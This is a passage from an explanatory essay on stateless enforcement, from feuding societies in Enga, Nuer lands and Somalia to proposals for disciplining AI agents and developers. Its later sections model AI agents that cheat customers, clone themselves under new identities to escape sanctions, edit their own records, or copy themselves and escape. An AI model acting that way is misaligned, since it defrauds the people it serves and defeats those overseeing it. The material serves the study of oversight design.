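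Suppose one side starts with three times the other's strength. Treat p₁ and p₂ as shares of the resources, and assume both sides always put the same fraction of what they have into the next fight.

| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger side's chance or share | Ratio of resources after one fight | After two fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 1.7 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |

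When m is 0.5, the weaker side does better than its strength would suggest and gradually catches up. When m is 2, each victory gives the stronger side the resources to win a larger one, and it soon has almost everything. In this version of the model, the balance can last only if m is below 1, which is Hirshleifer's condition that fighting effort must have strongly diminishing returns.

His second condition is that people must have enough left to live on. Suppose two equal rivals have 100 units each, and each divides them between production and fighting to earn the most it can. In the simplest version of the model, each puts a fraction m/(2 − m) into fighting. With m at 0.5, that is a third, leaving 67 units for production. With m at 0.9, it is 82%, leaving only 18. If each side needs 20 to survive, the system then breaks down even though neither has defeated the other.

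According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can break down into hierarchy, in which someone rules, or into what he calls *amorphy*, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves too much for a territory to be worth guarding.

The model helps separate a power gap from its consequences, which also depend on m. A large gap may do little harm if m is low, and even a small one can end the balance if m is high. The model is hard to test on historical cases because nobody can observe m directly. The two-sided version also leaves out alliances, which feuding societies relied on to restrain strong men. A side with strength 3 will probably beat either of two rivals with strength 2, but the rivals' combined strength of 4 exceeds its own. Such alliances become harder to form when few independent leaders are left, as in Iceland.

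### Would competing protectors merge?

Some libertarians have proposed that people in a modern society could buy protection from competing firms. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that this market would end in something very like a state. When clients of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right, they may fight. He considered three outcomes:

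- One agency usually wins, and the loser's clients switch to it.
- Each agency wins near its own base, so people join whichever one is stronger where they live.
- The agencies are evenly matched and tire of costly battles, so they agree to accept the rulings of a common judge.

In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system. Nozick's first outcome works like a high value of m, except that the winner gains customers instead of land. Customers want the agency that can win, and each new customer makes it more likely to win.

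Tyler Cowen, an economist, argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that the firms could reach a similar result peacefully. To avoid fighting, they would need agreements about how to settle disputes between their clients, and some way to punish a firm that broke them. They could then use the same arrangements to act as a cartel, by punishing a firm that charged lower prices or refusing to deal with a newcomer.

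David Friedman replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994) that peace requires agreements only between pairs of firms. Two firms that agree on an arbitrator save the cost of fighting, whatever the rest of the industry does, and an established firm has the same reason to agree with a newcomer. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, he had already conceded that two or three firms covering a whole country might conspire against their customers. He thought ten thousand could not, because customers would leave any group that tried.

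The reply shows that cooperation does not automatically lead to collusion. But having many firms, which makes a conspiracy difficult, also makes separate agreements cumbersome. Ten firms need at most 45 agreements, whereas a thousand could need almost 500,000. Many of those firms would seldom meet, but the rest would save a lot of trouble by adopting common rules and arbitrators, which would recreate the network that worried Cowen. Friedman's answer also requires that larger firms have no great advantage in fighting. If m is high, customers have good reason to choose the largest firm even if it treats them badly.

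### Rifles and pigs in Enga

Enga clans fought with bows and arrows until 1990. Wiessner recalls taking her lunch up a hill to watch one of these wars. In *Toward peace*, Wiessner and Pupu report that young men began using shotguns and M-16 rifles in 1990 and took control of the fighting between clans. Their evidence includes 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions.

| Period | Average deaths per war |
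|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The wars of 1991–2010 killed 4,816 people. In a population of 400,000 to 500,000, that is an average of about 50 to 60 deaths per 100,000 people a year, at least five times the rate Friedman cited for Iceland's last wars.

The guns made it easier for young men to start fights and harder for elders to stop them. A bowman needed many companions, which gave older men a chance to object. Young men with rifles could ambush people without the clan's approval. One elder told Wiessner that when he tried to settle a conflict in the old way, armed youths told him that his day had "come and gone". Clans also hired gunmen, known as "Rambos". A man who fights for strangers for pay has little local land or goodwill to lose, so under the honesty condition he has few reasons for restraint.

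From 2005, the wars became shorter and less deadly. Between 1991–95 and 2006–10, the share of wars that killed more than fifty people fell from 9% to 1%, and the share that killed between one and five rose from 23% to 74%. Wiessner and Pupu credit much of this to village courts, where local magistrates apply custom and arrange compensation, usually in pigs. At the level handling conflicts between tribes, 98% of cases ended in an order for compensation, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. In the state's District Courts, only 10% of cases led to a fine or prison, often because witnesses did not appear.

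A 1974 law authorised these courts, so they were not purely private. The branch that arbitrates in wars dates from 1982, but it could not stop the fighting during the worst years of the 1990s. Wiessner names economic exhaustion as the first reason for peace, ahead of the courts and Christianity. The courts seem to have given people an honourable way to stop fighting once they wanted to, much as the leopard-skin chief did among the Nuer. The 98% figure measures what the courts ordered or arranged, not how many pigs changed hands. Because the number of wars kept rising until about 2009, the falling average may partly reflect a larger number of minor fights.

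### Enga from 2024 to 2026

The peace did not last. In February 2024, an ambush in Enga's Wapenamanda district killed at least 49 people, according to *The Worsening Trend of Violence in Papua New Guinea* (Alois 2024). *Papua New Guinea*, a profile by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), gives an estimate of 60 to 70, based on accounts from eyewitnesses and perpetrators. Even 49 deaths is more than twice the average for an entire war in the early 1990s. The government and the leaders of the two alliances negotiated a ceasefire in March, and UCDP recorded no further deaths in that conflict that year.

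In 2025, two other tribes in the district, the Yakuman and the Yangukim, began fighting. In October, a leader from each side agreed to a ceasefire, and the National Court judge Ellis then ordered one in *Re Tribal Fighting in Wapenamanda* (2025). An official report to the court blamed illegal rifles and hired gunmen who had "no regard for tribal relationships or traditional rules of engagement". By November the conflict had killed 31 people. The two sides reached a peace agreement on 21 November, according to UCDP's *Yakuman* entry, but three days later PNG Haus Bung's *Wapenamada Conflict Continues Despite Peace Agreement* (2025) reported that the violence continued.

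The state has also tried to remove the guns. Waide (2026), in *PNG's lethal Tsak Valley raid and deeper crisis over guns, policing, trust*, reports that police raided two places in Enga's Tsak Valley on 2 January 2026 and five people died. Police said they had come under fire and recovered two M16 rifles. Relatives accused them of killing innocent people, but many other residents supported the raid. A local man told Waide that people kept guns for protection against their tribal enemies, and that prominent men were often expected to contribute weapons. A clan that disarms alone is as exposed as a peaceful family next to a raider, so each clan may keep its rifles even if all would be safer without them.

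In May 2026, the National Court ordered another ceasefire, in Kandep district, and gave two clans fourteen days to reach a peace agreement (EMTV, *National Court Orders Ceasefire in Kandep*). In June, three people died in Laiagam after a dispute that police say began at a compensation ceremony (PNG Haus Bung, *Enga Police Appeal for Calm Following Laiagam Killings*, 2026). By August, Enga's governor was backing a national gun amnesty (Dumavi, *Ipatas Backs Gun Amnesty in Enga Province*, 2026).

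The newer death counts use different methods from Wiessner and Pupu's, so we cannot tell from them whether Enga is now more or less violent than in the 1990s. They do show that the recovery of 2005–2010 was fragile. Forsyth (2024) argues in *The state of contemporary intergroup conflict in the Papua New Guinea Highlands* that the most prominent change of the past thirty years is the state's entanglement in local conflicts, which has weakened both official and customary ways of preventing violence. In the Wapenamanda case, for example, the leader who spoke for the Yangukim was also the district's member of parliament and the national transport minister. He told the court that he wanted peace, but when a leader on one side also holds national office, the other side may find it hard to see the state as neutral.

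### When nobody knows who fired

Rifles also made it harder to settle killings among the Nuer, as the anthropologist Sharon Hutchinson, who did fieldwork among them in the 1980s and early 1990s, describes in *Nuer Dilemmas* (1996). A man who killed with a spear usually knew whom he had killed, and other people often saw him do it. In a large gunfight, nobody might know whose bullet had hit the victim, so it was unclear who had to undergo ritual purification and whose relatives owed the cattle. Nuer also debated whether a death from a bullet created the same dangerous bond between killer and victim as a death from a spear.

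During Sudan's second civil war, rebel commanders encouraged Nuer fighters to think that killing in a "government war" required neither purification nor compensation. This view served the commanders, since a soldier who owes cattle for every death is less willing to fight. The exemption came from the commanders and their war, and would have been possible without rifles. The Nuer case is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of weapons alone, but it shows how a feud system can stop working when people can no longer establish who is responsible for a death.

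### When specialists punish better

Most people who punish wrongdoers in these societies do so alongside their ordinary work. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) examines when a group does better by leaving punishment to specialists. In the paper's model, each producer can contribute to a common benefit at some personal loss. Enforcers produce nothing but share the benefit, and can harm producers who have not contributed, also at some personal loss.

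If the enforcer can punish effectively enough, cooperation is highest when he punishes an offender once, as harshly as he is willing to, and everyone then goes back to cooperating without boycotting the offender.

Adding a boycott to punishment can weaken the punishment, because the enforcer accepts the burden of punishing only to share in future cooperation, which a boycott reduces. Suppose he expects a future benefit of 50 and will give up as much as 50 to protect it by punishing. A boycott would harm the offender by 20, but it would also reduce the enforcer's future benefit to 30, and he would then give up no more than 30 to punish. The table shows the total harm to the offender.

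| Harm caused by each unit the enforcer spends | Enforcer alone | Enforcer and boycott |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 |

An effective enforcer therefore deters more when the community leaves punishing the offender to him. If he is ineffective, combining his punishment with the community's works better. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach this result with a more general model, in which each extra unit of punishment does less harm than the last.

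Specialist enforcers also reduce the damage from mistakes. If one missed contribution ends cooperation across a whole community, and one person in a hundred slips in a given period, collapses will be common. With an enforcer who also fails once in a hundred times, cooperation collapses only when both the person and the enforcer make a mistake, or once in 10,000 times. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the anthropologist I. M. Lewis's study of Somalia as one of many accounts of small offences starting major feuds.

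The community still has to discipline the enforcer in this model. If he fails to punish an offender, the producers all stop cooperating, and he loses his share of the benefit. A specialist who can take what he wants by force would worry much less about this threat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky recognise that danger but treat it as similar to the problem of getting enforcers to choose the right level of punishment. The threat also works only if people agree on whether the enforcer has misbehaved, and they did not agree after the Tsak Valley raid.

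The result explains what a society could gain from specialists, but not why states arose. An Icelandic lord could take over a district without showing the farmers that they would cooperate better under him.

### Conquest and survival

The four pressures help to explain why private enforcement weakens, but many systems ended because foreign governments took control. British forces defeated the Nuer while their feud system was still working, and Australian administrators imposed peace on the Enga from the 1950s. A society without a central treasury or a permanent army may be easier to conquer, although the Nuer themselves had conquered large areas of Dinka land without a ruler. Even where such a weakness led to defeat, it does not show that people could no longer settle their own disputes. We cannot know how these systems would have coped with modern wealth and populations if foreign governments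 had left them alone.

Strong governments do not always displace private enforcement. Masten and Prüfer point out that community enforcement persisted in China and India while European states were taking over commercial disputes, even though both countries had comparatively strong and unified governments.

Somalia has the most discussed modern example of a surviving private enforcement system. Under Somali customary law, or *xeer*, men belong to groups of relatives who pay and receive compensation together, traditionally a hundred camels for a man's death. Elders negotiate the settlements. The system outlasted colonial rule and Siad Barre's dictatorship, and people continued to use it to settle disputes after the central government collapsed in 1991.

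In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare in Somalia from the last years of Barre's government with figures from 2000–2005. Fourteen had improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality. He concluded that Somalis were better off without a state than they had been under Barre.

That conclusion is plausible because Barre's government was so predatory, but critics object that it shows little about how well customary law works. Other poor countries also benefited from better medicine and cheaper telephones in the same years. Somalis abroad sent home large sums, and foreign agencies provided aid. The figures for both periods are unreliable. They also combine very different places, since Somaliland in the north-west had built its own government, in which clan elders had a formal role.

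The political scientist Ken Menkhaus gives a less uniform picture in *Governance without Government in Somalia* (2006), describing a patchwork of clan elders, religious courts, local administrations and businessmen's private guards. Customary law worked best between clans that could credibly threaten each other, and members of weak clans and minorities often could not get compensation. This fits both the honesty condition and Hirshleifer's model, since a strong clan loses little by cheating people who cannot fight or take their trade elsewhere.

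In Mogadishu, businessmen funded Islamic courts that had their own militias and offered more reliable protection than clan negotiations. The courts united, defeated the warlords who had divided the city, and took control of it in June 2006. This resembles both the shift towards specialists that Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model favours and the dominant agency that Nozick predicted. Ethiopian troops drove the courts out six months later, so it is unclear whether their rule would have lasted.

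## Can reputation and exclusion discipline AI agents?

Researchers have begun to ask whether the methods of medieval courts and merchants could keep AI agents honest when they buy data or write code for customers. Such an agent may be able to escape a bad reputation by copying itself and returning under a new name. A Nuer killer could not easily change his identity, because his neighbours knew him and his relatives had to help pay compensation for what he did. Most of the research so far consists of proposals and mathematical models, since trade between agents is still new.

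### Outlawry for software

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, borrow most directly from medieval law. They start with an agent that has no owner to sue. For example, an agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers, keep running after its builder dies, and cause a loss years later. Maritime courts have long faced a similar problem with ships whose owners are abroad or hidden behind other companies, and they can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating some agents the same way, whether or not the agents are conscious.

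The punishment would resemble outlawry, and they cite Hadfield and Weingast on how it can work without a strong state. Put in order, the main steps are:

1. A registrar checks who operates the agent and what software it runs, and gives it a credential that it needs in order to trade.
2. An agent that does wrong loses its registration.
3. Other agents refuse to serve it, and any that continue to do so risk sanctions themselves.
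4. The companies behind the large models that agents run on check a list of sanctioned agents and turn them away.
5. The rules may also let others seize the outlaw's assets without liability.

The third step addresses second-order free riding by punishing those who fail to punish. The fourth step may matter more, because only a few companies can afford to train the best models. It would not stop an agent that runs on a model anyone can download, though that agent might have to use a weaker model.

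The fifth step is the riskiest, because it gives agents a reason to accuse rich rivals. In Iceland a court had to pronounce a man an outlaw before anyone could take his property. The software version would likewise need a trustworthy tribunal at the second step.

Leibo and colleagues also sketch a version with collective liability. Each agent would have a supervisor and peers with a duty to watch it. If it did serious harm, the supervisor might face restrictions, the peers might go on probation, and later agents from the same source would get closer scrutiny. A replacement for the wrongdoer would need someone to vouch for it, much as a newcomer to a Californian prison needed a gang.

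It is uncertain whether any of this would deter an agent. Losing money deters only if whoever chooses the agent's actions, whether the agent itself or a person behind it, cares about the loss. Exclusion can help even without deterrence by taking a faulty agent out of operation. Leibo and colleagues did not test either effect, but they acknowledge that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, which is the main obstacle.

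### What a fresh start is worth

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. Customers entrust an agent with an amount b of business each period, and a better reputation brings in more. The agent keeps a share f as its fee if it is honest, or takes a larger share s if it cheats. A cheat pays r to start again, and its new identity attracts only b₀ of business. The weight on the next period is δ, as in the honesty condition.

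In the simplest case, reputations change so slowly that the agent expects the same amount of business every period. Permanent honesty then beats cheating once and starting again as an honest newcomer when

f·b/(1 − δ) ≥ s·b − r + δ·f·b₀/(1 − δ).

In the baseline for their numerical work, the fee is 6% and a cheat can take 70%. If the largest possible amount of business is 100, a reset costs 5 and a new identity attracts 1. Their formula then gives these values:

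| Weight on next period (δ) | Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 24 | 23.5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 65.5 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 48 | 24.1 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 120 | 66.1 |

When δ is 0.9, the agent with the middling reputation stays honest and the one with the best reputation cheats. The honesty condition does not predict this result because it treats the gain from cheating as fixed, whereas here an agent with a better reputation also has more to steal. Each extra unit of business adds 0.6 to the value of honesty, f/(1 − δ), but 0.7 to the value of cheating. When δ is 0.95, each extra unit adds 1.2 to the value of honesty, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting.

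The cost of a reset matters most for agents with little to lose. Suppose δ is 0.95 and a new identity is free. A newcomer could steal 0.70 every period, each time under a new name, instead of earning an honest fee of 0.06. Stealing would be worth 14 over time and honesty 1.2. Even an established agent with business of 20 would do better to steal and then start over as a newcomer. A reset cost of just over 0.64, the difference between what a newcomer can steal and its honest fee, would keep both honest.

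In this simple case, reputation alone is enough if the future fees from each unit of business are worth more than the agent could steal from it, and if a reset costs more than a newcomer gains by stealing.

Real newcomers might also stay honest because they expect their business to grow, and real cheats might rebuild quickly. Gatta and colleagues solved a fuller version of the model by computer and found that the simple formula was accurate when reputations changed very slowly, but less accurate the faster they changed. They also found that cheating generally paid in fewer situations when a cheat had to start from nothing than when it could keep its old name and a damaged score, because a long track record is worth something even after a bad review. The model has not been fitted to any market. It probably overstates how effective reputation would be, because it assumes that every cheat damages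 its reputation.

### Records that can be edited

The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model kept accurate records, but an AI agent might be able to erase or fake its own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports a result by the economist Harry Pei that when players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players, though it can sometimes survive among those with medium lifespans.

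Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) examines players who can leave signals out of their records, like a seller who can influence which reviews later customers see. Very short-lived players do not cooperate because they have too little future to protect. Those with medium lifespans sometimes do, but only where a player gains more from cheating an honest partner than from cheating another cheat.

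The result for long-lived players is surprising, because in the honesty condition a longer future always helps. It is probably partly explained by the fact that a player who can hide his bad dealings gains from good entries but loses little from bad ones. Once he has plenty of good entries, another adds almost nothing. An agent that can run indefinitely and edit its own history might therefore be especially hard to discipline.

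Researchers can already examine one public system, ERC-8004. It is a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator controls. According to *AgentValve* (2026), it has been live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, since January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity and another collects customers' ratings. A third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no working version on the blockchains it studied, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes that registry as not yet meaningfully populated.

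The ratings are easy to manipulate. *AgentValve* reports that they rarely come with any declared evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. If customers trust agents that score at least 90, one top rating is enough to raise the median rated agent to that level on every blockchain measured. An owner could supply that rating from a second identity. The identities are also transferable tokens, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation that somebody else earned. These findings do not measure how many agents have cheated their customers.

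### The victim who never chose to deal with the agent

Even perfect records would not help everyone. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect customers to favour agents that can prove who is behind them, but identify four limits to relying on private choice.

The most important limit is that reputation and exclusion may not protect strangers. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so she could not check its record beforehand and has no business to withdraw afterwards. The vehicle's customers may hear about the accident, but they were not hurt and may like the cheap rides. An agent can therefore keep a good reputation with its customers while doing a good deal of harm to other people. Hadfield and Weingast's model had a similar gap, since its rules did not have to serve a peasant whose help nobody needed for a boycott.

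In feuding societies, relatives partly filled this gap by pursuing a killer whether or not he had ever traded with the victim. Pursuit is much harder when the killer is a program on rented computers and nobody knows who owns the program.

The other three limits apply even between willing trading partners. An agent may lie about its identity or present false credentials. Some of its partners may prefer secrecy, as a money launderer would. Others may choose not to check, because checks take time and drive away customers, and a business that never checked can say it did not know. This last limit is second-order free riding again, since each business would rather the others did the checking.

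Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should eventually require agents to register and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. They make a legal argument and do not estimate how often each problem would occur. However rare cases like the pedestrian's are, giving customers better information would not help her make the agent pay.

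### Credentials, bonds and owners

The proposed remedies do different jobs, and most need an institution behind them.

| Remedy | What it adds | What it needs behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Shows which agent is acting and what it may do | A registry that can refuse or cancel it |
| Posted bond | Gives the agent something to lose | Somebody to hold the money and decide when the agent forfeits it |
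| Link to a human owner | Gives a victim someone to sue | A registry to record the owner and a court to enforce the claim |
| Separate record for each kind of work | Stops skill at one task from vouching for another | Honest people or programs to check the work |
| Limits on trust | Caps what fake identities can steal | No court, but victims still bear losses below the cap |

In Gatta and colleagues' model, a bond can make honesty the better choice. The agent with business of 100 that preferred to cheat when δ was 0.9 stays honest if it must post a bond of 20 and tying up that money costs it 3% each period. Honesty is then worth 54 and cheating about 45.5. But the bond costs the agent a tenth of its fee. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger bond never increases the effort that already honest agents put into their work, and may reduce it.

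If a computer can check the work, for example by running a program's tests, software can hold a bond and pay it out without a court. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that such jobs need little trust. Open-ended research is hard to check, so a customer needs either an agent with a good reputation or expensive supervision. Customers therefore rely on reputation most for the work where ratings are hardest to verify.

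In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a system that keeps a separate record for each kind of work and gives more weight to stricter checks. In their invented example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. Another has done only 50 but has also completed 30 expert-reviewed security audits with an 85% success rate. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, their system would rank the second agent higher, whereas a single overall score would probably put the first ahead. They have not tested the system, and they warn that agents and reviewers could collude.

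*AgentValve* proposes capping the total payments that honest agents will risk on any part of a network. If the cap for a group of agents is 100, a cheat cannot raise it by adding a thousand fake members. The cap limits the damage from fake ratings without anyone having to identify the cheat.

Linking the agent to an owner would help the pedestrian most. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that AIs would run but identifiable people would own. It could hold property and be sued, and every act on its behalf would need a digital certificate. A public registry would let others confirm almost instantly that an agent could, for instance, spend up to $10,000. They argue that an AI that copied itself and escaped would find it hard to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. That is plausible for reputable sellers, but Arbel and colleagues acknowledge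 that some businesses would rather not know who their customers are.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that there will always be an owner to hold liable. The owner may have died or hidden behind shell companies, or may argue in court that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Hadfield and Koh agree that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. For agents whose owner is known, Leibo and colleagues suggest reviving the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave to trade with and that capped the master's liability. An agent would have to keep a similar fund, or insurance, to cover the damage it might do. If nobody can find an owner, Leibo and colleagues would make the agent itself the defendant, as maritime law does with a ship. A court could then seize the agent's money or its right to trade, but the victim would be paid only if the agent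 had enough money.

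## Could AI developers hold one another in check?

An AI agent may escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name, but the company that built it cannot easily do the same. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have offices, shareholders and thousands of staff, and each expects to face the same few rivals next year. They also operate under governments with courts and police. But the limits on how fast these companies build more powerful models are still mostly promises. Eleven weeks after the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reposted by Ya Libnan, found "no new laws, no real enforcement".

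### Few firms with lasting names

The leading developers are few enough for each to monitor the others. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, and 15 agreements would link every pair of them. They also deal with each other repeatedly, because they recruit from the same pool of researchers and often depend on the same suppliers.

A reputation for care may be worth money to AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This arrangement largely avoids second-order free riding, because the recruits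 wanted the job at Anthropic anyway and give up nothing by explaining their choice.

Amodei offers no figures to show how strong the effect is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead rival companies about its importance. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI in order to lead them towards safer practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

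Investors, at least, do not seem to have punished Anthropic for caution. On 30 November the company said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. This is weak evidence, because the company had only just listed on the stock market and its share price was volatile.

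People in this debate mostly take their historical comparisons from banking and arms control, and they don't use Iceland's chieftains. A comparison with the chieftains shows a drawback of having only a few companies. If one of six companies defies the rest, it faces at most five opponents, and if two of them side with it, the split is three against three.

### Noticing a breach

Rivals can test any model that a company sells. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. But a rival cannot see how a company trains its models or what an unreleased model does on the company's own computers. Customers cannot see these things either, and they usually have less expertise.

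A developer's own staff see much more. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) describes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month because he thought the company and its competitors were behaving irresponsibly. Joe Benton, who had also left, wrote that safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Ya Libnan reported that in November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Resigning can warn the public, but it also means the company loses someone who might have noticed the next problem.

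Amodei's main proposal for detecting breaches, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside inspector who works inside the company. Evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that they would have desks, badges and company laptops. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable.

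Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day that "we will do the same" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is useful, but a bank does not choose its supervisor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, his example of a non-profit evaluator, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The article acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It also claims that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five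 years. If that figure is right, the payment is probably the greater concern, since a firm with $200 million a year to lose has a strong reason not to upset its client.

It is even harder to check how fast a company is advancing. Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on the use of AI to build better AI, and compares it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The column instead compares the speed limit to the 1963 test-ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside a data centre might be able to tell whether it is training a new model, but only at companies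 that let them in.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

An earlier set of promises shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken its word. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

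The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score on this was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. This may reflect peer pressure, but all six were also in the first group to sign, and large developers of AI models have more to report than companies such as Apple.

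A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public evidence, so these scores do not measure how often companies broke their promises. A company might have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. A rival would have to rely on much the same documents, so it could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or kept it without disclosing the evidence. Wang and colleagues note that the White House created no way to monitor what the companies did.

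The wording also caused problems. For example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which could mean many things. The scope of the promises changed too. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A company far behind the leaders could therefore release a much-improved model that only the September version covered.

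A developer can also rewrite its promise. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

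This change has a reasonable defence. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the new policy also promised regular reports on risk. An Enga clan reasons similarly when it keeps its rifles because its enemies have kept theirs, though Anthropic has not made that comparison. But the new promise is weakest when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to take risks. Because Anthropic changed its own policy openly, rivals also had no broken rule to cite.

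The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has similar gaps. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
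4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed President Trump's "super intelligence" accord, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

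The accord also gives no one the authority to interpret it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. In Hadfield and Weingast's model of boycotts, people give up trade to punish a breach only if they can predict how others will judge it, and six auditors with six methods would make that difficult. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in stricter standards for the work.

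The signatories met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same January date. These commitments are more precise than most of the 2023 promises.

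### Bearing the cost of punishing

One AI developer has already punished another. Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (August 2025) reported that Anthropic had cut OpenAI off from its Claude models for breaking the terms of service. But Anthropic was the injured party, since the dispute was over a competitor's use of its product. The case more closely resembles a Mentawai family demanding payment for its own pig than a group of Turkana warriors beating a deserter.

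AI developers could punish a careless company by, for example, refusing to sell it access to their models or no longer sharing research with it. There is no well-known case of developers acting together to punish another for unsafe conduct, although quiet refusals to share information would leave little trace. Finding someone willing to punish is usually a problem, but it may be less of one here because developers compete with the company and might even gain from its losses. For the same reason, people will suspect that the punishers only wanted to hurt a rival.

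Competition law reflects that suspicion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working together on safety could draw regulators' attention. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Keeping that promise would mean two leading competitors joining forces, which competition authorities exist to examine. Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) that American law might prevent even a pause that the companies could verify.

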